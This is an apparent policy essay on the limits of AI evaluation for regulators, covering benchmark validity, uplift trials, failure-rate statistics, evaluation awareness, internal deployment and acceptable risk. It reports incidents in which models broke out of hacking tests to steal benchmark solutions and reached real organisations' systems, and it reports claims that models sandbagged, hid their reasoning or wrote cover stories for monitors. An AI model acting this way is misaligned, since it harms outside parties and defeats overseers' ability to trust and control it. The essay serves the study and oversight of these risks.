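So far AITE is small and has little to do with dangerous capabilities. It started with three tests and results from one model. According to NIST, all three tests involve analysing images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting similar results on new data and tasks. A regulator couldn't use AITE to decide whether a model can help with a weapon, but AITE's method of keeping the data private while publishing the scores would suit tests for that.

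Outsiders can't check whether secret test questions are any good, and the questions may stop being secret if a developer logs the test. Testers could let independent experts review the questions in confidence, and publish old questions as they replace them.

Even a secret test becomes less useful as models improve. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, found that many tasks in these benchmarks are no longer informative. The tasks that are still useful are difficult, and recent models have improved most on them. Researchers think some of these tasks are relevant to real risks. If 90 of 100 questions have become easy for every model, an overall rise from 92% to 96% looks minor, but it means that correct answers to the ten hard questions have risen from two to six.

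*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that a regulator learns less about a model from the same score as the benchmark ages. Reporting results on the hard questions separately would help, and so would replacing a test before most models pass it.

### Does the test measure what its name promises?

A test can be secret, difficult and well run but still measure the wrong thing. Such a test lacks what researchers call construct validity, because its score does not reflect the ability or tendency it is supposed to measure.

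A benchmark called R-Judge, for example, asks models to read records of what AI agents did and to label each one safe or unsafe. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) calculated the score for answering "unsafe" every time without reading anything. In the current version, 52.7% of the 571 records are unsafe. The constant answer therefore catches every unsafe record (a recall of 1) and is right 52.7% of the time (a precision of 0.527). R-Judge combines the two numbers into a score called F1:

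F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.527 × 1 ÷ 1.527 ≈ 0.69

Labelling every record unsafe earned a higher F1 score than five of the 21 real models with valid results, even though all five could distinguish safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A company that chose its safety monitor by F1 could end up with one that flags everything, and its staff would soon ignore the alarms. An easy fix is to use balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on safe and unsafe records. A monitor that flags everything would then score 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

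Labels such as "reasoning" and "knowledge" may not reliably describe what a benchmark measures either. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared how 56 benchmarks rank models. Two tests of reasoning should agree with each other more than either agrees with a test of knowledge, but they generally didn't. In some cases, tests with the same format agreed more than tests of the same ability.

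Most tests may rank models in much the same order because the best models are better at nearly everything. The tests might then be measuring different abilities that happen to rise together. Whether or not this is right, a regulator can't infer from a high "reasoning" score that a model is particularly good at reasoning.

Safety scores have a similar weakness, because an overall score can hide a serious gap. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) examined HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that testers use to see whether models refuse. The models' passes and failures did not follow the single pattern expected if a general tendency to refuse harmful requests explained the results. A model that refuses 99% of requests in nine categories and 20% in the tenth averages about 91%. If the tenth category is biological weapons, the average is a poor basis for deciding whether to release the model.

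Regulators should therefore ask for a separate result for each danger. Testers can also decide what claim they want to support before they choose a test. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends stating the intended interpretation, the population, the procedure and the decision that the score will inform. NIST's draft TEVV-Athlon framework is similar. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for building tests around an organisation's own objectives. Designing tests this way takes more work than running a standard benchmark, and it makes companies harder to compare unless they also run some of the same tests.

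### Questions for models and trials with people

For a regulator concerned about misuse, uplift trials are more informative than question sets, because a model's correct answer doesn't help someone who can't follow it.

In the DualChem study, people with bachelor's degrees in chemistry scored about 32% on dual-use chemistry tasks without a model and about 48% with one, according to Sehwag. That is a substantial improvement, and these participants already had more training than the novices in many threat scenarios.

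If the tasks were comparable, participants with a model did about as well as the average model alone, and much worse than the best model. The participants may have asked poor questions or distrusted good answers. A model's score can therefore overstate how much it helps an ordinary user.

Scale's announcement doesn't give the number of participants or describe how they were assigned to groups, and both affect how reliable the result is. A hypothetical trial might record only whether each person completes a task, with success rates of 32% without the model and 48% with it. With 50 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement would run from about −3 to +35 percentage points, so the model might have made no difference. With 200 in each group, it would run from about 6 to 26. If participants chose their own group, even a large trial could mislead, because more motivated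 chemists might be more likely to choose the model.

The tasks in trials with people also usually stop short of making anything dangerous, as in AISI's study of virus protocols. Trials with harmless laboratory work would fill part of this gap. But trials with people are slow, and developers release models every few weeks, so they can't run a large trial for each one. It would make sense to screen every model with questions and keep the trials for models that come close to a capability threshold.

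### Errors on the way to the answer

Question sets and uplift trials usually score a finished piece of work. An AI agent may take hundreds of actions to finish a task, and can do damage in the process. Two agents might both repair a fault in a hospital's booking system, but one might first copy every patient's record to an outside server. A program that checks only whether bookings work again would give both agents the same score.

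El Filali and Bedar argue that testers should examine an agent's behaviour over time and how consistently it succeeds. An agent that usually works but sometimes deletes files may have an excellent average score. They also point out that an agent can fail because of an ambiguous task or broken test software, and that a final score does not distinguish these failures from a lack of ability.

In July 2026, three organisations found that models had acted against real outside systems during tests. The best-known case is the attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July. OpenAI had reduced the tendency of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype to refuse requests, and was testing them on a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym. The models escaped to get the benchmark's solutions, which they took from Hugging Face's database. If OpenAI had looked only at the answers, it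 could have counted stolen solutions as successes. The theft was evidence of impressive hacking ability, but not of the particular skills the benchmark was supposed to measure.

The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own hacking test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment. In the most serious incident, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data.

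The earliest of these incidents dated from April, so Anthropic took about three months to find it. Two of the organisations hadn't noticed anything before Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. A score based on whether the model found the hidden flag would not have shown any of this.

AISI discovered its own incident a week after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol. Unlike Anthropic, AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and it had disabled the filters that normally block hacking. It found that the actions caused no real-world harm, but this was partly because a volunteer maintainer of the targeted software recognised the malicious code and refused it.

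Some of AISI's tasks were also faulty. The instructions sometimes led agents to believe, wrongly, that they couldn't solve the problem without going outside the test. That may have encouraged them to do so, but it doesn't fully explain why they did, because some agents went outside the test even when they had everything they needed.

Reading the full record of a run can reveal such behaviour, but 141,006 records are too many for people to read, so AISI searched them with software and had experts examine the results. It had explained its use of this technique in October 2025, as listed in its *Science of Evaluations*, but in July it had no system monitoring the tests live. It is now adding live monitoring, tighter limits on internet access, and checks that the intended solution works.

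An agent may do worse on a test without internet access than it would for real attackers, who use the internet. Testers could use a simulated internet or allow connections only to approved sites, but they should disclose the restriction along with the score.

### What 300 clean trials prove

Serious misbehaviour is usually rare, so testers may run a model hundreds of times and never see it. They can use a simple calculation to work out how much reassurance a clean record provides.

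Suppose a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The conventional upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

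| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures that rate would mean in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A model that passes all 300 trials might never fail, or it might fail thousands of times in a million uses. We can't tell which from the test alone, so the result doesn't mean that the model fails 1% of the time.

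In Anthropic's figures, six of 141,006 runs had a serious failure, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, testers would have about a 1.3% chance of seeing even one such failure in a test of 300 runs. They would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance.

The rule also depends on the trials being independent, which they often aren't. Four of Anthropic's six runs used the same scenario, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real website. At AISI, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. If a developer runs 30 scenarios ten times each, and the ten runs of a scenario always turn out the same way, its 300 trials count as only 30, and the upper bound is about 10%.

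Failure rates also vary widely with the model and the conditions. AISI counted an unauthorised action in nine of 43 runs with Mythos 5 and in one of 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, so a single rate pooled across all the models would not describe any of them well.

Making the bound ten times smaller takes ten times as many trials. Testers often learn more by concentrating on situations where they expect failures, such as very hard tasks, but then they can't treat the failure rate they find as an estimate for ordinary use. Several safeguards can protect better than one. If two safeguards each miss 1% of attacks independently, together they miss 0.01%. But the same trick may defeat both, so testers need to test the two together. Monitoring after release also matters, because that is when the million uses happen.

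### When real use differs from the test

The rule of three applies only to uses like those in the test. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the safety benchmarks it surveyed rely on isolated exchanges of one message and one answer. Real users hold long conversations, upload documents and connect models to other software.

Suppose 1% of a million uses are long conversations, and the model fails in 10% of those but never in a single exchange. It will fail 1,000 times. A developer that tests only single exchanges will see no failures even after three million trials, and the rule of three would then suggest a failure rate of no more than one in a million. That limit is correct for single exchanges but does not apply to long conversations.

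Attackers don't pick their requests at random. If one phrasing in 100,000 gets past a safeguard, a random sample of requests will probably miss it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and share it with others. Ordinary users' behaviour therefore gives little indication of how well a safeguard withstands deliberate attack, and testers need red-teamers to search for weaknesses.

Tests can also place fewer limits on models than real use does. AISI's agents had open internet access and no hacking filters, which the public doesn't normally get together. AISI therefore warned against using 122 runs to estimate how often models would misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic said the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour in its own incidents. That is plausible, but the tests can't confirm it because they ran without those safeguards.

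Developers can narrow the gap between test conditions and real use by basing tests on real conversations, while protecting users' privacy, and by testing the finished product as well as the model. They can also release a model to a small group first and compare its behaviour there with the test results. A regulator could ask for a short list of the known differences between the test and the intended use, which would help it decide what to monitor after release.

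### Models that may recognise a test

Even a realistic test may fail to predict real behaviour if the model can tell that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). The model might behave more carefully than it would with real users, which would make it look safer than it is. It might also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. The score would still be a lower bound on the model's abilities, but it could be far below them.

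The incidents of July 2026 provide evidence of a less familiar problem, in which models mistook real systems for part of a test. Anthropic's three models responded differently when signs appeared that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real. In two, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise anyway. It didn't stop on those grounds in any of them.
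- Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
- An internal research model worked out that its target was real and stopped, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

Anthropic is cautiously optimistic because the newest model behaved best. But the three scenarios were different, so this was not a controlled comparison, and one run by one model is very little evidence of a trend. AISI was less sure what its agents had believed, and its analysis gave a "mixed picture" of when they understood that they were affecting real people.

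Bad behaviour in a test is also ambiguous, because a model that attacks a target it believes to be fictional might refuse to attack a real one. That is only partly reassuring, since Mythos 5 misjudged whether its target was real. The safer goal for developers is a model that avoids serious harm even when it thinks nothing is real. Anthropic plans more training on this after Mythos 5 went further than the company wanted.

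Testers can look for evaluation awareness in the reasoning a model writes while it works, which is how Anthropic learned what its models had concluded. But a model may not write down everything that affects its behaviour. Testers can also give the model the same task with and without obvious signs of a test. If its behaviour changes, they know the original result is unreliable. If its behaviour stays the same, the model may be consistent, or it may have recognised both versions as tests.

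Testers who suspect sandbagging can train a copy of the model on similar tasks. A sharp rise in its score after very little training would suggest that the model already had the ability, although it could also have learned something new. This method requires deeper access than most outside assessors get.

Making tests more realistic also helps, but it makes it harder for a model to tell when it is acting on a real system. Hacking tests commonly include convincing details, so a realistic target, Anthropic noted, wouldn't itself be clear evidence to a model that it had left the simulation. As tests become more realistic, testers have to rely more on secure barriers and live monitoring, and less on the model noticing the difference.

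## What evaluation cannot decide

Even if testers solved all of these measurement problems, a regulator would learn only what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. It still wouldn't know who will use the model, what they will connect it to, or how much danger the public will accept. Most evaluation commitments also concern a company's decision to release a model, and a lot can go wrong before that decision or long after it.

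### Models that stay inside the company

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. More than two dozen sources described models that were difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests. They said some models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only or to stop training new ones.

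The companies had doubts about their models and held them back, which is all that most commitments about release could require. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Neera Tanden, a former White House adviser, who argued that companies shouldn't release technology they can't control. The companies hadn't released these models, but their staff could still use them.

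Internal use can be riskier than public use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that companies often give their own staff "helpful-only" models. A company may also let an internal model read its private code, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Customers would notice if a public chatbot began behaving strangely, but outsiders can't see what an internal model does. Internal models are also too useful for companies to give up easily.

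Companies leave some models unreleased for reasons other than danger. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a "Model 2" that it had no plans to release, saying it routinely trains exploratory models for its own research. But staff were using Model 2 "heavily", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic was less confident in its risk assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models.

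Evaluation can help here if it happens before staff give a model wide permissions and again whenever they add a tool. But internal models don't come in distinct versions. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January and then adjusts it every day in February. Each change looks too small to justify a new test, but by March the system is substantially different.

Testing can also be dangerous itself, as it was in the attack on Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some evaluations after last summer's incidents while they added monitoring and guardrails. A rule that only required more testing before release might have led to more such incidents.

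Internal models therefore need security rules, live monitoring and incident reporting whether or not they are released. The law provides some of this. The EU's code requires signatories to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, and California and New York require a report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Regulators learn much less about ordinary internal use. Neither state defines how much in-house use is "extensive" enough to require a review of risk assessments, and the regular summaries the states receive leave out the underlying data.

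Whether the EU AI Act covers internal models is open to argument. The Act covers models placed on the market, but one of its recitals can extend this to a model that a company builds into a system for its own use. Kwon and Casper think this would cover most internal models. Even so, they expect regulators to see mainly a company's general safety framework, because the detailed model report is due only when a model goes on the market.

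*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) calls for companies to report on the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of their internal models. Regulators could go further and station inspectors inside the companies, as the United States does at nuclear plants.

Mills's sources were anonymous and her story contains no test results, so outsiders can't tell how dangerous the models are. But Anthropic's reply supports the main point: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A week later, Anthropic announced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve the next one. Unlike its pause on general releases, the wait at least restricts internal use.

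Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wanted the public to hear directly from the worried employees. California requires large developers to give such staff an anonymous way to raise concerns internally, while New York's law does not. The difference matters because outsiders learned about the problem from employees rather than from a required disclosure.

### Published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can train the model further. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that even small changes of this kind can override built-in safety features. A safeguard test on the published version therefore measures protections that users may quickly remove.

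A better test is to remove the safeguards from a copy of the model, train it on the dangerous task, and judge the model by how that copy performs. This has to happen before publication, because the developer can't recall copies afterwards. In June 2026, Anthropic responded to the American export order by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, which would have been impossible if people had already downloaded the models.

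Requiring a licence to publish the weights of models above some level of ability would give the test a consequence, but it would also burden researchers and small companies that rely on open models, and a developer in another country could ignore it. In Normal Tech's *AI safety is not a model property*, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor suggest a lighter rule, under which anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to monitor and report misuse. This would cover a cloud company that runs the model for customers, but not a criminal who runs it on his own machines.

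Narayanan and Kapoor also want regulators to ask how much an open model adds to existing risks. In 2024 they judged that open models added little to the risk of automated searches for software flaws, but a lot to the risk of fake intimate images. Their question is still a good one, but their judgment about software flaws is now badly out of date, since AISI has found that recent open models are only months behind the best closed ones.

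### The user and the setting

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying who is using it and where. Their best example is phishing. A phishing email may tell an employee that a deadline is near and that she should open a link. The email is ordinary. The harm is in the linked page, which the model that wrote the email has no access to, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails.

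They apply the same reasoning to biology, where students would ask most of the same questions as a bioterrorist. They therefore want most defences to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites. In their view, red-teamers should build the best attack they can and warn defenders about it, rather than ask whether people can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. Outsiders would have to lead this work, since a developer that found an attack it couldn't prevent would have to admit that it was releasing the model anyway.

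The essay makes exceptions for material that is harmful whatever the user intends, such as sexual images of children, and concedes that its argument is weaker for accidents. Cullen O'Keefe replies in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some protections belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings, so blanket statements either way don't help.

The later evidence favours O'Keefe's more modest position. The DualChem results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because models were poor at judging which questions were dangerous. But in AISI's virus study, a model gave novices more help than the internet did, so the model's ability matters too. And no malicious user asked for the attack on Hugging Face. A model that tends to break out of tests keeps that tendency wherever it is used, so testing the model is a sensible way to look for it.

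In some settings, a model's performance can't be scored at all. A foreign ministry may want security, trade and a minister's re-election from the same negotiation, so it can't just ask which model gives the best advice. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, call defining success there "partly a political act". They propose testing models on small, bounded tasks and leaving people to combine the results.

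Rules for particular uses, monitoring after release, and liability are also needed here. Liability is the least developed of these. If a thief uses a phishing email written by a model to empty someone's bank account, the developer, the company that built the email product and the bank might each have been able to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that nobody has a good way to divide the responsibility. An evaluation could at least help a court establish what the developer knew.

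### Harms that build up across society

Centre for Future Generations' *We have no Science of safe AI* lists job losses, concentrated markets, environmental damage and loss of privacy among the risks of AI. A test of one model can easily miss these risks, because they depend on how many people and companies use the model.

Suppose five employers each use a hiring tool that wrongly rejects 2% of good applicants. If the tools are different and their errors are independent, the chance that all five reject the same good applicant is about three in a billion (0.02^5). If all five use the same tool and it always makes the same mistake about the same person, the chance is 2%, so all five would reject 20,000 out of a million good applicants. The test score is the same in both cases. Pozniak and Sania raise a similar worry that allied governments buying from the same few suppliers could all make the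 same error at once.

Evaluation can produce the 2% figure and show which applicants are affected, but someone else has to find out how many employers use the tool. Incident reports would probably miss the problem, since one rejected application doesn't look like an incident. Employment statistics, competition law and privacy law are better suited to it, and a government can use all of them without access to a model.

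### The pace of competition

A company can pass every test and still add to a race that leaves everyone too little time for safety work. In August 2026 OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That same month Anthropic concluded that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Both decisions may have been right for the models concerned, but neither company's tests could establish whether the industry as a whole was moving too fast.

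Rivals also limit what one company's restraint can achieve. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reported that when Anthropic refused some military uses of Claude and the Defense Department cut its use of the model, OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns.

These commitments lack a limit that applies to every developer at once, such as a licence for the largest training runs or an agreed delay between models. In November OpenAI's chief scientist proposed industry-wide limits on development. Mills reports that Sam Altman called the proposal the most important thing the company had published in a while. Tests could show when a developer had reached such a limit, but governments or the companies together would have to choose it, and somebody would have to enforce it across borders.

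### How much risk is acceptable?

Other dangerous industries state how much risk they will accept, usually as a chance of harm. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). For a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year, that allows one such failure every 20 years. British nuclear rules treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

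AI companies mostly set thresholds for a model's capabilities rather than for the probability of harm. Knowing that a model can complete a 32-step attack is useful, but estimating the probability of harm also requires estimates of how many people would try such an attack, which targets they would choose and how often the defences would stop them. Even a perfect estimate would not settle how much harm is too much.

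Suppose two governments learn from the same accurate evaluation that releasing a certain model would raise the yearly chance of a successful attack on a country's power grid from 1% to 2%. The release would also help hospitals and banks find flaws in their software. In Country A, engineers could restore power within hours, so its government thinks the benefit is worth the risk and approves the release. In Country B, the equipment is old and a winter blackout could last for days and kill people, so its government refuses.

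Both governments have read the test correctly. But Country A's approval also puts Country B at risk, because a criminal can use the model in Country A to attack Country B. A test can't establish whether Country A was entitled to accept that risk on Country B's behalf.

Even one government can react differently to similar scores. OpenAI's updated GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether agents can reproduce known software flaws, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that the White House did not publicly object when OpenAI released its update in June, while Mythos 5 was under export controls.

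There may have been a good reason for this. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) explains that the order followed reports of a jailbreak of Fable 5, which Anthropic had not immediately fixed, so officials were considering more than ability. Axios also mentions reports of personality clashes. Without published criteria, outsiders can't tell how much each factor mattered. Allied governments were already using Mythos to find flaws in critical systems, and evidently valued that access.

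Many companies avoid stating an absolute limit by comparing a new model with an older one or with a rival's. Because the baseline moves, small increases in risk can add up. If each model is 10% riskier than its predecessor, the risk after ten releases is about 2.6 times the original level (1.1^10). Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk could rise in this way without anyone detecting it.

In American aviation, the regulator rather than the manufacturers sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) argues that regulators should do the same for AI through "democratically legitimate processes", because developers currently set the limit implicitly when they choose their safeguards. For at least one developer, Stelling and colleagues found no evidence that it had asked the public or regulators what risk they would accept.

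Developers can fairly object that a legislature knows little about these models and might choose a meaningless number. Some harms, such as discrimination, are also hard to quantify. Even so, a regulator can set the limit and leave the company to show that its model stays below it. The company's expertise helps it show this, but gives it no special right to decide how many members of the public it may endanger.

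### Should regulation start with tests?

The best argument for basing other rules on evaluation is that many of them need a measurement. A licence needs a condition that someone can check, and a court deciding whether a developer was careless will want to know what the developer's tests found. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that on 10 June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing for cyber-attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research.

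Two days later his company received the export order. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, and the company argued that models already on the market carried the same risk. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. Still, if there had been an agreed test, the two sides could have argued about its results and not only about each other's motives.

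Narayanan and Kapoor's essay partly supports this view. They complain that policymakers settled on a threshold of 10^26 training operations "rather arbitrarily", and better measurement is the obvious way to choose a less arbitrary one. But not every rule has to wait for a test. A government can require companies to guard their weights, report break-ins and log what their agents do without knowing any model's score.

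A different objection is that companies ignore bad results. The Ada Lovelace Institute interviewed 16 experts in early 2024 and concluded that worrying results "rarely lead to significant slowing" of development or release. One interviewee described companies that avoided running evaluations so that nobody could blame them for flaws later. Another said many companies tested without first deciding what result would be acceptable, which left the response to executives' judgment.

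That finding needs some updating, because a test result has since changed a release. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking, it limited the strongest of those abilities to trusted testers. But OpenAI chose both the threshold and the response, so the institute's case for outside power to compel action still stands. The institute gives the example of the US Federal Trade Commission, which made the pharmacy chain Rite Aid delete its facial recognition models and banned it from using the technology for five years.

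The institute considers evaluations most useful for exploring new risks, next most useful for investigating a particular company, and least ready to serve as a condition of sale. It doesn't conclude that governments should simply require companies to pass a test. A compulsory test would encourage developers to train their models to pass it, much as Volkswagen installed software to cheat on emissions tests.

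Some critics think testing can do harm by making unsafe products look respectable. AlgoSoc (2023) called the Bletchley summit an effort at "safety washing" to which world leaders had lent their legitimacy. Safety cases are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to deploy. Ziosi and colleagues warn that relying on them may create a false sense of safety, because they can't rule out unknown dangers.

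AISI has always refused to certify models as safe, but a customer who reads that a government institute tested a product may mistake testing for certification. Abandoning the tests would be a poor remedy, since companies would presumably keep releasing models, and everyone would know less about them. A better remedy would be to publish, with each result, the dangers that nobody tested for and the name of the person who judged the remaining risk acceptable.
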